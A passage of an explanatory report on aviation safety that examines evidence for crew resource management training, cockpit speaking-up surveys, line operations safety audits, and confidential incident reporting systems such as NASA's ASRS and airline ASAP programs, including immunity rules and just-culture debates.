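- The fifth, which they proposed themselves, put the reason first. People will always make errors, so a crew needs ways to avoid them, catch them before they do harm and limit the damage from those it misses. This required a company that did not punish honest error, an idea they took partly from James Reason.

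A sixth generation, from the early 2000s, added training in anticipating threats from outside the cockpit, such as weather. Pollitt and colleagues think the numbering makes a slow, uneven development look tidier than it was.

None of these versions persuaded every pilot. A small group, whom colleagues called cowboys, boomerangs or drongos, rejected the ideas however instructors taught them. Pilots' attitudes also worsened in the years after the first course, even with regular refreshers. Courses that assumed American attitudes to rank met resistance in countries where people see challenging a captain as an offense.

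The Navy's survey provides some evidence against decay. Navy aviators did not become less positive about CRM between 2000 and 2008. Crews of fighters and other tactical jets, who had been the least positive, became more so after the Navy tailored the course to their work in 2000. But the survey measured whether aviators found the program useful, and a pilot can find it useful without wanting to hear a junior's objections.

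By 2026, the main complaint was that CRM had become routine, more than that pilots resisted it. Pollitt and colleagues describe operators reducing courses to a "checkbox" exercise of recycled slides, lectures and solitary e-learning, although the subject is working with other people. Regulators have tended to add topics after accidents while giving little guidance on what to teach on each. Pilots often write the courses without help from anyone trained in how adults learn. The US armed forces still use the seven skills they adopted in the 1990s. The review also cites research in which many co-pilots hesitated to speak up when they did not feel safe doing so, even after more than four decades of training meant to solve that problem.

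This is more an informed opinion than a measurement. Its four authors have worked as captains, CRM trainers and examiners as well as researchers, and they chose their literature without a fixed search method. Firmer evidence is lacking because, by their account, few researchers have evaluated CRM in recent years, even though the earlier reviews called for more evaluation. Most of the favorable evidence therefore concerns courses from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody can be sure that it applies to an online module in 2026.

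### Fewer accidents?

The largest claimed safety gains come from the US military. *CRM Effectiveness*, a training page from the FAA, reports that the Military Airlift Command, which introduced CRM in 1985, had 51 percent fewer accidents in 1986–1990 than in 1981–1985. The command had nearly 1,000 aircraft and flew at least 700,000 hours a year. Navy helicopter accidents fell by 28 percent after crews began CRM training in 1987, and the accident rate of the A-6 Intruder, an attack aircraft, fell by 81 percent after its crews began the training in 1988.

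The FAA page gives no accident counts, and without them a percentage is hard to judge. If 15 accidents were split at random between two equal periods, the second would have five or fewer, a drop of at least half, about 15 percent of the time. A drop from 100 to 50 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Even then, the comparison has no untrained group flying similar aircraft in the same years, so it cannot separate the effect of the training from that of other changes. A service that starts a safety program after an unusually bad run will also probably see an improvement whether or not the program works. According to the page, such comparisons are not statistically meaningful for commercial airlines.

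The arithmetic for a single airline shows why. If serious accidents occur independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ accidents in a period, the probability of exactly k is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!. Take a large airline that averages two serious accidents a decade, and suppose that CRM halves this to one. Three calculations follow:

- Without any training, the airline would still have a 14 percent chance of a decade with no serious accident at all.
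- With training that really halves the risk, there is about a 39 percent chance that the decade after it has as many accidents as the decade before, or more.
- With training that does nothing, there is about a 40 percent chance that the number falls anyway.

The airline would need roughly 45 accidents before the change and 23 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halved rate at the usual 5 percent significance level. Starting from two accidents a decade, that would take more than two centuries of flying on each side of the change. Helmreich and colleagues had already called it invalid to credit CRM with a decline in one organization's accident rate. They suggested counting incidents, which are more frequent, but warned that crews who have learned about coordination may report more of them.

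The Navy has more accidents to study than any one airline. O'Connor and colleagues examined the 238 most serious non-combat accidents to its tactical jets and helicopters from fiscal 1997 through 2007. Each had killed or permanently disabled someone, destroyed an aircraft or cost more than $1 million. Investigators attributed 69 percent of them at least partly to a CRM failure. To test whether the underlying accident rate had changed, the researchers simulated 10,000 histories with a constant rate and compared them with the real yearly numbers. CRM-related accidents did not vary significantly more from year to year than chance would allow, with p-values of 0.22 for jets and 0.09 for helicopters, both above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

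This result does not show that CRM failed, because every year in the sample came after the Navy had introduced the training. If CRM had cut accidents sharply in the late 1980s and the rate had then stayed low, the result would look the same. The test also ignores the order of the years, so it could miss a gentle decline. Helicopter accidents averaged about nine a year, so chance alone would typically move the annual count by three in either direction. The study therefore found no evidence of an effect, but it could hardly have found any unless the effect had grown or shrunk considerably during those eleven years.

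Earlier naval research is also inconclusive. A 1991 study reported fewer accidents from aircrew error, but a 1999 study found no effect. The share of serious accidents involving a CRM failure rose from 45 percent in 1986–1990 to 56 percent in 1990–1996 and then to 69 percent. Crews may have become worse at working together, but there are other possible explanations. Investigators who have taken a CRM course may look harder for such failures, and if fewer accidents have mechanical causes, human causes account for a larger share. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also changed how naval crews trained, and new aircraft required many of them to retrain. An experiment that withheld CRM training from some squadrons would give a clearer answer, but O'Connor and his coauthors considered it unethical, given the existing evidence that the training improves teamwork.

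Data from the whole airline industry provide a larger sample, but they make it harder to separate the effect of CRM from other causes. Engines became more reliable over the same decades, and simulators, navigation and weather forecasting improved. Large US airliners had to carry ground proximity warnings from the mid-1970s and collision warnings from the early 1990s, and in the 2000s they gained systems that compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. These devices complicate estimates of CRM's effect because they prevent some of the same accidents. A captain who ignores his co-pilot may still pull up when the terrain alarm sounds, avoiding a crash whether or not the co-pilot had learned to speak up.

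## Surveys and in-flight observation of crews

Accident investigators and simulator researchers rarely see ordinary flights, on which somebody makes a mistake or has a doubt and the aircraft still lands safely. To learn about these flights, researchers have surveyed crews about their beliefs and how often they keep quiet, and have sent trained observers to sit behind the pilots and record what happens.

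### What pilots say they believe

Helmreich and Merritt surveyed more than 15,000 pilots in over 20 countries. Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues summarize the results in *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*. Pilots everywhere liked their job. Like the Navy's aviators, they widely believed that emergencies do not impair their decisions. They also agreed that a true professional leaves personal problems behind on entering the cockpit. When a pilot told a CRM seminar that "Checklists are for the lame and weak," the psychologists saw the same sense of invulnerability.

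The surveys also measured power distance, the degree to which subordinates accept unequal power. The researchers asked pilots whether juniors should question a superior's decisions and whether leaders should consult their crews, then converted the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Among pilots from 22 countries and territories, those from Morocco, the Philippines, Taiwan and Brazil accepted hierarchy most readily. Irish, Danish and Norwegian pilots accepted it least, and Americans also scored low.

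Korean pilots were more accepting of hierarchy than American pilots, which gives some support to Gladwell's account of Korean Air, but five other groups scored higher than the Koreans.

Airlines also differed widely. At one, 68 percent of pilots believed the company would act on their safety suggestions, while at another only 19 percent did. Yet 57 percent of pilots at the second airline said they knew the correct channel for a safety concern, so many knew where to send a suggestion but did not expect the company to act on it. Helmreich and colleagues do not name the two airlines or their countries, and some of the gap may reflect national differences. Even so, training pilots to be more assertive with their captains would not fix these pilots' doubts about the company.

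### Who stays silent, and why

Attitude surveys do not show how often people stay silent. Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 crew members about occasions when they could have spoken up about safety. The crew members reported staying silent on half of those occasions.

The blog post *Speaking Up?* (2017) reproduces the figures by rank, all from one European airline. On a scale from 0 (never speaking up) to 100 (always), captains averaged 87, flight attendants 58, co-pilots 31 and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, 28. The study defined speaking up as challenging someone of higher status, so it is unclear what captains, who outrank everyone aboard, were rating. Flight attendants spoke up about twice as often as the pursers above them, so silence did not simply increase down the ranks. This is possibly because flight attendants can take a worry to the purser,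 whereas pursers have to take it to the cockpit.

Each person also recalled one occasion of silence and gave the reasons for it, often more than one. These were among the most common:

| Reason for silence | Captains | Co-pilots | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
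| Conflict between safety and efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |
| Difference in status | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |

Only 11 percent of co-pilots blamed the difference in status, which is surprising given how often accident investigators cite the captain's authority. Some may have described the same problem as a fear of spoiling the relationship, since pilots who fall out still have to spend the day together in a small cockpit. The remedy depends on the reason, however. A standard phrase for challenging the captain may make an awkward moment easier, but it will not help a co-pilot who expects the captain to ignore him or a flight attendant who expects punishment.

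The respondents answered from memory and decided for themselves what counted as a safety matter. Some of their unspoken doubts were probably mistaken, and in other cases a colleague may have fixed the problem first, so a score of 31 does not mean that co-pilots let 69 percent of dangerous errors pass.

*Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* (2020) reports a survey of 1,490 aircrew at a European airline about psychological safety, the belief that colleagues will not punish or humiliate someone for speaking up. Within a team, this belief helped explain the link between status and speaking up, and why people who found their leader more inclusive spoke up more. For pursers speaking up to the other team, what mattered was how safe they felt within their own. The survey cannot establish whether feeling safe leads people to speak up or the reverse, because people whose colleagues have listened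 to them may feel safer as a result.

### How a line operations safety audit works

In the 1990s, Delta Air Lines and Helmreich's group at the University of Texas wanted to know whether pilots used their CRM training on ordinary flights. They had observers watch crews from the jump seat, a spare seat in the cockpit, on 480 flights instead of asking the pilots. The method became the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) sets out the procedure, which is voluntary. An airline does not need the FAA's approval and does not have to share its results.

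Management and the pilots' union sponsor the audit together, and the FAA advises an airline not to begin without the union's endorsement. At least a month beforehand, both send pilots a letter promising that the data will stay confidential and that nobody will be disciplined for what an observer sees. Most observers are active pilots at the airline. Some airlines ask management and the union for separate lists of candidates and choose only people who appear on both. The observers train for two or three days on scripted cases, make one or two trial flights, and review those with a trainer before continuing.

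Before each flight, the observer asks the crew for permission and walks away so they can discuss it. If they refuse, the observer finds another flight without questioning them. On board, the observer takes brief notes without names, dates or flight numbers, and interrupts only if the flight is in serious and immediate danger. Crews often ask afterward how they did, but the observer must politely decline to say.

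The observer then writes an account of the flight and codes what happened as threats, errors and undesired aircraft states. A threat is something the crew did not cause but has to manage, such as a thunderstorm or a fueling mistake by ground staff. An error is something the crew does, or fails to do, that departs from its intentions or the airline's expectations. An undesired aircraft state is a position or condition, such as an unstable approach, that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the safety margin.

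In one of the FAA's training cases, the captain lets the speed fall 15 knots too low in a turn. The co-pilot eventually points it out, and the captain thanks him and speeds up. The observer should record one error that nobody caught in time and one undesired aircraft state that the crew corrected. In another case, the co-pilot runs a checklist from memory, against the rules, and the captain notices but says nothing. Everything is set correctly, but the observer still records an error that the captain detected and ignored.

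An analyst checks the codes against the written account. Representatives of the airline's departments and the union then review the data and delete any "error" that did not break a procedure. The final report gives the airline a short list of targets, such as fewer unstable approaches or a simpler checklist. Pilots hear the main results and what management plans to do about them. The FAA recommends repeating the audit after three years.

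### Threat and error management

The coding scheme grew into a method of training pilots called threat and error management, which Merritt and Klinect (2006) compare to defensive driving in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*. Like the last two generations of CRM, the method trains crews to anticipate threats and catch errors, but it also covers warning systems and well-written procedures.

Suppose a crew expects that air traffic control may change the runway late in the approach. The pilots brief the alternative in advance so a change will not force them to rush. If one of them still enters a wrong altitude, the other may catch it when cross-checking. If that fails, they can still notice the aircraft leaving its assigned altitude and correct the deviation before it causes harm.

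### What observers found

Merritt and Klinect report on more than 4,500 observed flights at 25 airlines. Crews faced about four threats on a typical flight and managed about 90 percent of them without making an error as a result. Crews made at least one error on about 80 percent of flights, with an average of about three per flight. They failed to detect or respond to roughly 45 percent of the errors. About 25 percent of all errors had consequences, with 6 percent leading to another error and 19 percent to an undesired aircraft state.

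At least a fifth of all errors, then, got no response from the crew and had no consequence. Some were trivial, and in other cases the crew may have been lucky. This supports the suspicion that accident reports exaggerate the danger of any single missed error. It also means crew members can fail to check each other properly for a long time without noticing.

James Klinect, who heads the organization that collects these observations, presented later figures at a 2013 safety conference, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. By then the archive had more than 20,000 flights from over 70 airlines. Crews made at least one error on nearly all of these flights, and about 35 percent of the flights reached an undesired state, such as a deviation in speed or altitude. The higher error rate does not necessarily mean that crews were flying less carefully, because the archive had added many more airlines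 and observers may have become better at spotting errors.

Klinect's most relevant findings for CRM are about whether pilots point out each other's mistakes. The monitoring pilot rarely called out a colleague's speed deviations during manual flying, although procedures require it. When an approach became unstable, the monitoring pilot was more likely to speak up if weather or air traffic control had contributed than if the cause was poor flying, which is harder to mention to a colleague. The NTSB had seen a similar pattern in accidents, where crews often did not challenge a captain's poor decisions, but Klinect's evidence comes from flights that mostly ended well.

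Four percent of the flights had an unstable approach. Only 3 percent of those crews abandoned the landing, while 87 percent continued and landed without incident and 10 percent landed long, short or well off the centerline. Each uneventful landing gives a crew a reason to continue the next time, and a co-pilot who calls for a go-around has to argue against that experience.

Figures on deliberate rule-breaking are less consistent. In audits of three airlines in 1997 and 1998, Helmreich and colleagues classed 54 percent of errors as intentional, and only 2 percent of those had consequences. Klinect found that about 20 percent of intentional errors had bad outcomes. The samples differ, but a tenfold gap suggests the coding may have changed too. Klinect also found an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no deliberate breaches and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Deliberate breaches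 may lead to unintentional errors, or careless crews may commit more of both.

### Continental measures again

Continental Airlines conducted the first full audit of this kind in 1996. It found problems with checklists and a lack of clear guidelines on when to abandon an approach, which might explain the airline's unstable approaches. Continental formed committees from several departments to work on solutions and gave all its pilots a one-day course in threat and error management. According to a Continental safety director quoted by Merritt and Klinect, a second audit in 2000 found 70 percent fewer approaches that failed the airline's stability criteria. Checklist use had also improved.

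Unstable approaches, unlike crashes, are common enough to measure. But the airline reported on itself, the published account gives no flight counts, and there was no comparison airline. The audit also cannot separate the effect of the course from that of the other changes.

Smaller improvements are hard to distinguish from chance. The FAA gives a hypothetical example of an airline that reduces unstable approaches from 16 to 12 percent of flights and concludes that its changes worked. If nothing had changed and observers watched 300 flights each time, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would still appear about one time in six.

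Many airlines have trouble acting on the results. Klinect said they often hand the data to managers who are already busy with the latest crisis, which seems more urgent than anything in an audit.

### When the methods disagree

Pilots probably behave better when they are watched, but some crews still openly discussed breaking procedures in front of the observer. At one airline, Helmreich's observers saw crews in one fleet skip checklists, a problem that neither the airline's own flight checks nor FAA inspections had revealed. Crews seem to have let observers see such shortcuts because they were promised no punishment, though the promise may work only for shortcuts that pilots do not consider shameful. Crews who refuse an observer may also fly differently from those who agree.

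Pilots can also misjudge themselves in surveys. Some told Helmreich that emergencies do not affect their decisions, but in his group's earlier audits, difficult conditions led some crews to perform at their best and caused others to break down.

However, an observer cannot see a doubt that a co-pilot doesn't voice. Like the NTSB's accident files, audits therefore cannot show whether a silent co-pilot missed an error or noticed it and said nothing. The 45 percent of errors that drew no response include both cases. Bienefeld and Grote's respondents could report their own silences, but only about problems they had noticed.

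## Voluntary confidential reporting

If nobody voices a doubt in the cockpit, others learn of it only if someone reports it afterward. Since 1976, US aviation workers have been able to make such reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and many airlines have since set up their own programs.

### TWA 514

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was descending through cloud toward Dulles Airport. It was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles out when the controller cleared it for the approach without giving an altitude. The pilots took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. The captain noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one route into the area, discussed it with his crew, and decided that the clearance still allowed 1,800. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, 25 nautical miles from the airport, and all 92 people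 aboard died.

A United crew had survived the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had no way to warn other airlines. That is the usual lesson, but United also saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA, because it had shown the approach to several of its other pilots and they all read the chart correctly. A United representative did contact the Dulles tower, and came away believing that controllers would in future give the clearance closer to the airport. TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970, warning that unclear approach clearances could lead to disaster. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December and cancelled the notice the following June.

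According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*, the NTSB found that the FAA contributed to the accident by failing to resolve a confusion it had known about for several years. TWA's pilots might have learned of United's experience through a shared reporting system, but such a system would not have made the FAA act on a warning it already had. The FAA similarly failed to act on the close calls near Washington before the 2025 collision.

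Witnesses at the TWA inquiry also said that pilots and controllers often did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The witnesses wanted a reporting system that would give pilots and controllers immunity.

### The FAA's first scheme

In the spring of 1975, the FAA launched a program that promised to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if one person reported it within five days. The waiver did not cover recklessness, gross negligence, willful misconduct, crimes or accidents. But the form went to FAA headquarters, and anyone who wanted anonymity had to request it on the form, where the FAA promised it only as far as the law allowed.

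Hardly anyone used the reporting program while the FAA ran it. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, says in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA received no reports in the first six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites congressional testimony that reports later increased about tenfold under NASA, which implies that the FAA received at least a few.

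Pilots had reason to be wary of reporting to the FAA. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near collisions in the air, at first with immunity. It revoked the immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and it abandoned the program because it was receiving too few. Many participants also believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted data. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that a reporting system would not work if the FAA received the reports. When NASA took over, the aviation organizations still asked for changes, including the removal of airline names from the database, before they would recommend the system to their members.

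The near-collision program comes closest to testing the effect of immunity, because the FAA withdrew immunity while the program was running, but distrust over the data may have grown at the same time. The move to NASA in 1976 changed the recipient, the handling of names and the FAA's promises all at once, so we cannot tell from the tenfold increase which change mattered most.

### One report through ASRS

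Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a report he made himself in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an article about a proposed system for AI incidents. He was flying around California when a controller told him to stay out of a block of busy airspace. Another radio call drowned out the words that distinguished "remain clear" from "you are cleared", so he thought he had permission to enter and flew through a corner of it. The mistake had no consequences, but another pilot could easily mishear the same phrase in heavier traffic.

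Under the FAA's current terms, a pilot in this position has ten days to send NASA a form, on paper or online. The form has an identification strip for the pilot's contact details, and the rest describes the event, mostly in the pilot's own words. NASA first sends reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities. At least two analysts then read each remaining report. Most of the analysts are experienced pilots or retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline.

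If something in a report is unclear, an analyst can telephone the pilot, but only while NASA still has the identification strip. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. In 1979, according to Eisenbraun, analysts wanted to call about 16 percent of the people who filed reports and reached about 70 percent of those. Analysts also remove identifying details from the account, replacing many airport names with "ZZZ".

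The analysts then code the event so that researchers can search for it. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one record, from a cargo flight at night in icing conditions. The codes give the weather, the phase of flight, the failed components, a communication breakdown and the outcome, which was an emergency landing. The record then gives the pilot's own account of a warning about the slats, the movable panels on the front of the wing.

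ASRS does not check whether reports are true. William Reynard, then its director, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that his analysts were not allowed to contact other people to confirm or refute a report, and did not have the resources to investigate. The public database therefore records what people say happened. It also leaves out most reports; in 2018, analysts were selecting only about 7 percent for it.

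If a hazard looks urgent, NASA sends an alert to someone who can fix it. On a moonless night in the late 1970s, a controller cleared a pilot near Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. His report was the second to describe this hazard. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. Two reports were enough because both pilots described the same altitude in the same place, which the FAA could check.

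Reports need not involve a mistake by the reporter. After pilots reported blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert, NASA issued an alert, and the operator eventually repositioned the mirrors. According to Connell, about 42 percent of reports don't involve a violation.

The system received about 3,000 reports a year at first and 32,000 a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). In 2017 it received 94,302, although its budget had stayed flat since 1997. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, and NASA issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

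Some of this growth reflects changes in how reports arrive. Airlines can now forward copies from their own programs electronically, so the total may include reports from pilots who have never filled in a NASA form. Controllers filed 44.5 percent of the reports in an early count cited by Eisenbraun but only 3 percent in February 2026. They now have a separate program at the FAA, which more likely explains the drop than a decline in the problems they see.

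NASA credits ASRS with contributing to collision warning systems and to the 1981 rule against nonessential conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. These individual fixes are convincing, but NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

### What immunity covers

Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection. Use immunity means the FAA may not use the report, or anything it learns from it, as evidence against the pilot. Transactional immunity means the pilot escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. In Accascina's case, the controller might have seen him on radar and reported him. The FAA could then have investigated and recorded a violation, but his ASRS report would have protected him from a fine or a suspended license if he met the other conditions. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without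 transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

The FAA nearly tested this in 1979, when its administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to keep the reports anonymous but drop the waiver of penalties. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to abandon 116 because of the waiver. He said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. His regional directors also claimed that they had learned nothing significant from ASRS.

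Pilots, controllers and a congressional subcommittee objected. The subcommittee's chairman, John Burton, answered that the FAA had lost about 28 percent of the abandoned cases by not asking NASA about them within the allowed 45 days, and about 40 percent through other failings in its equipment or procedures. NASA's staff examined about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver did not apply in 21 of those cases, though the FAA's inspectors apparently did not realize this. These figures came from people defending the system, but they suggest the waiver was a smaller obstacle to enforcement than Bond had claimed.

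The compromise took effect that July. It put the ban on using reports as evidence into the regulations and narrowed the waiver. A captain's report had previously protected the co-pilot too, but now each had to file separately and prove that he or she had done so. Pilots whom the FAA had already found in violation became ineligible for the waiver; that bar now lasts five years. The waiver also does not apply if the event shows that the pilot lacks the competence to fly.

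The system's defenders had feared that the narrower waiver would ruin it, but the number of reports kept growing. Even so, pilots who no longer qualified may have stopped reporting, while others filed more because they now had to protect themselves individually. Reynard thought the old, broader waiver would eventually have led the FAA to end both the waiver and the program.

The hardest condition to apply is that the violation must be "inadvertent and not deliberate". In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), a case about a captain who landed an airliner at the wrong airport, a federal appeals court decided that an inadvertent act is one that does not result from a purposeful choice. Under this definition, a pilot who misreads the altimeter and flies at the wrong altitude qualifies for the waiver, but one who chooses not to check it does not, even if he did not mean to break a rule. The law firm Shackelford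 describes a later case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a judge's finding that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. A pilot can therefore report an honest mistake on time and still have his license suspended.

### Airline programs and flight data

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) includes the pilot's employer, which can retrain the pilot or rewrite a checklist. NASA can do neither, and once it has removed the identifying details from a report, it does not know which airline the report came from. The waiver binds the FAA but not the employer. Under ASAP, an airline, its employees' union and the FAA sign an agreement, and each appoints one member to a committee that reviews every report. The committee decides whether to accept the report, what went wrong and what to do about it, such as giving the crew a simulator session or changing a procedure.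 Members try to reach consensus, but if they cannot agree on how to handle a possible violation, the FAA's member decides.

The committee rejects reports that appear to involve crimes, alcohol or drugs, intentional falsification, or an intentional disregard for safety. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA does not impose a fine or suspension, although the pilot may have to complete training that the committee recommends.

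ASAP treats a report more leniently if it is "sole-source", meaning that everything the FAA knows about the event comes from ASAP. This rewards people for disclosing what they could have hidden. Deadlines are usually short, often a day after the end of the shift, but the committee can accept a late sole-source report because the FAA would not otherwise have learned of the event. When the FAA has independent evidence, such as a controller's complaint, it may still resolve the case with a warning or other administrative step.

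Most ASAP reports seem to be sole-source, meaning that the FAA would have had no other source for the information. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which runs a program for charter and business operators, received 760 reports on 432 events in the first half of 2026, and 703 of the reports (more than 90%) were sole-source. The others mainly concerned matters that air traffic control would have known about, such as declared emergencies. Airline programs may have a different mix.

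People still don't report everything, but airlines can find some of what they leave out through flight-data monitoring, which in the US is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. As at British Airways, software checks each flight's data for events such as hard landings, and a union representative can usually contact the crew in confidence. Under its own rules, the FAA can't use data from an approved program to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

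If the recorders show 40 unstable approaches at an airport and pilots reported two, the airline knows that most events of that kind go unreported. The two reports may explain why the approaches were unstable, for example because controllers keep crews too high for too long. Recorder data would not have revealed Accascina's event, because it would have shown an aircraft flying normally. He was in the wrong place because of what he thought he had heard.

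### Report counts and event rates

The number of reports depends on how often something happens, what share of those events anyone reports, and how many people report each one. Multiplying the three gives the total. Suppose an airline's pilots sometimes extend the flaps at too high a speed, which can damage them. Over three years, the airline's figures might look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
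|---|---|---|---|
| Actual events | 200 | 120 | 160 |
| Share of events reported | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Events reported | 20 | 48 | 16 |
| Reports per reported event | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total reports | 20 | 72 | 16 |

In the second year, better training cuts the number of events by 40 percent. Pilots have also come to trust the program, and often both members of a crew now file a report. The safest year therefore produces the most reports, and a manager who saw only the bottom row would think that safety had gotten much worse. In the third year, the airline disciplines someone who reported, and pilots file 78 percent fewer reports even though the number of events rises by a third.

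Flight data would reveal this mistake, because the recorders can count every overspeed. The airline has no such count for misheard clearances or fatigue, so the first row of the table is unknown.

Real figures are just as ambiguous. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, while regulatory violations fell from six to none. AIN (2025), a trade publication, lists the foundation's possible explanations, including the end of winter weather, better safety and fewer employees taking part. AIN thought lower participation might be the more likely explanation, because reports through other channels had stayed high. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the year's decline encouraging but said the foundation would watch for "reporting fatigue". The foundation received 2,079 reports in 2025 and 760 in the first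 half of 2026, which looks like a further fall and could mean that members are flying more safely or that they are tired of reporting.

Interviewing people chosen at random can give a better estimate of real rates than waiting for volunteers to report. NASA tried this with a survey of pilots, completing nearly 30,000 interviews over four years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *No Space for Aviation Safety at NASA* (2008) recounts that NASA closed the $11.3 million project in 2005 and withheld the results until Congress and the press forced their release in December 2007. Even then, according to this advocacy group, NASA officials removed information that scientists needed to analyze the results. NASA had become reluctant to publish figures that might alarm passengers, although pilots had trusted it with their names.

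Voluntary reports are still good evidence that a hazard exists. Mascia and colleagues use them in this limited way. Their software proposes combinations of causes that might lead to an emergency and scores each by whether parts of it have appeared in an earlier ASRS report. They specify that the score does not measure probability.

### Where to draw the line

All these programs promise to protect honest mistakes but not worse conduct, so they need a way to distinguish the two. One method is Reason's sequence of questions, which includes whether a comparable colleague would have done the same. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose approach is widely used in American hospitals, divides conduct into human error, at-risk behavior and recklessness. Under his approach, managers should console a person who slips, coach one who takes a risky shortcut without recognizing the danger, and punish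 one who consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. European Union Regulation 376/2014 protects conduct that fits a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence, willful violations or destructive acts.

These tests can lead to different judgments of the same act. If a co-pilot runs a checklist from memory, Marx would probably call this at-risk behavior and recommend coaching. Reason would ask whether the written checklist was workable and whether other pilots did the same. If pilots across a whole fleet had stopped using it, he would look for the fault in the system. Under the *Ferguson* ruling, the co-pilot might not get the waiver because the choice was purposeful.

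Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, thinks that the search for a better test misses the point. In *Just Culture* (2007) and later work, he argues that recklessness is a judgment that people make about an act afterward, usually when they already know that it ended badly. Terms such as "gross negligence" and "comparable colleague" leave wide discretion to whoever applies them. He therefore thinks it matters less where the line is than who gets to draw it. A manager may want to protect the company, and a prosecutor may never have seen a cockpit. The programs differ a good deal on this point:

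| Program or rule | Conduct it excludes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS waiver | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of competence | The FAA, then the NTSB and the courts on appeal |
| ASAP | Intentional disregard for safety, crimes, drugs or alcohol, falsification | A committee of the airline, the union and the FAA |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Gross negligence, willful violations, destructive acts | Employers, national authorities and courts |
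| Marx's method | Conscious disregard of a serious risk | The employer |

Reason's objection to no-blame rules applies only partly to Dekker, who still wants people to answer for harm. In later editions he recommends starting by asking who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. A pilot, for example, might answer for an error by explaining it to the people affected and helping to prevent another. This could work well inside a company, but it is harder to apply to someone who refuses to take part or keeps ignoring procedures after colleagues have objected.

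A more practical reply is to accept his point and share the decision among several parties. The ASAP committee includes the pilot's union alongside the employer and the regulator, and EU law requires employers to consult staff representatives before adopting internal rules. Neither arrangement is fully independent, because the FAA decides when an ASAP committee deadlocks and a European employer can adopt rules its staff oppose. Still, pilots are more likely to report to a body that includes someone they trust, and its members know what normal flying looks like.

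### Prosecutions and court orders

A company committee cannot stop a public prosecutor from bringing charges. In December 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a Boeing 747 under tow on the runway ahead and managed to stop. Nobody was hurt, but Dutch prosecutors later charged three air traffic controllers. An appeal court found them guilty but imposed no punishment. According to Dekker, controllers filed about half as many incident reports in the year after the prosecution began.

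Denmark, by contrast, passed a law in 2001 that guaranteed confidentiality and protection from punishment to people who reported aviation incidents. Danish controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system started and more than 900 in its first year. The law also made it an offense not to report, so the increase cannot be credited to trust alone. The Dutch drop of half in one year could also have had other causes. Still, both cases fit the history of the FAA's near-collision program, in which reports dried up after the agency withdrew its promise. Dutch prosecutors later adopted a policy of not prosecuting people over incidents they report unless there is intent or gross negligence.

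In the United States, the threat has come more often from employers and civil lawsuits. American Airlines' program for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the airline and the union failed to agree on protection from company discipline. That year, a federal court in Kentucky ordered the airline Comair to give ASAP reports to lawyers for the families of people killed when one of its jets took off from the wrong runway at Lexington in 2006. A court in Florida had earlier recognized a limited privilege for such reports in a case over an American Airlines crash in Colombia.

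The FAA's recent order on volunteered safety information restricts what the agency may release but not what a judge may demand from an airline, so it does not settle this disagreement. The families in the Lexington case also had a serious claim. If earlier reports showed that the airline knew its crews were confusing runways, those reports could be the best evidence of what it had failed to fix.

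## Safety management systems and the evidence that they work

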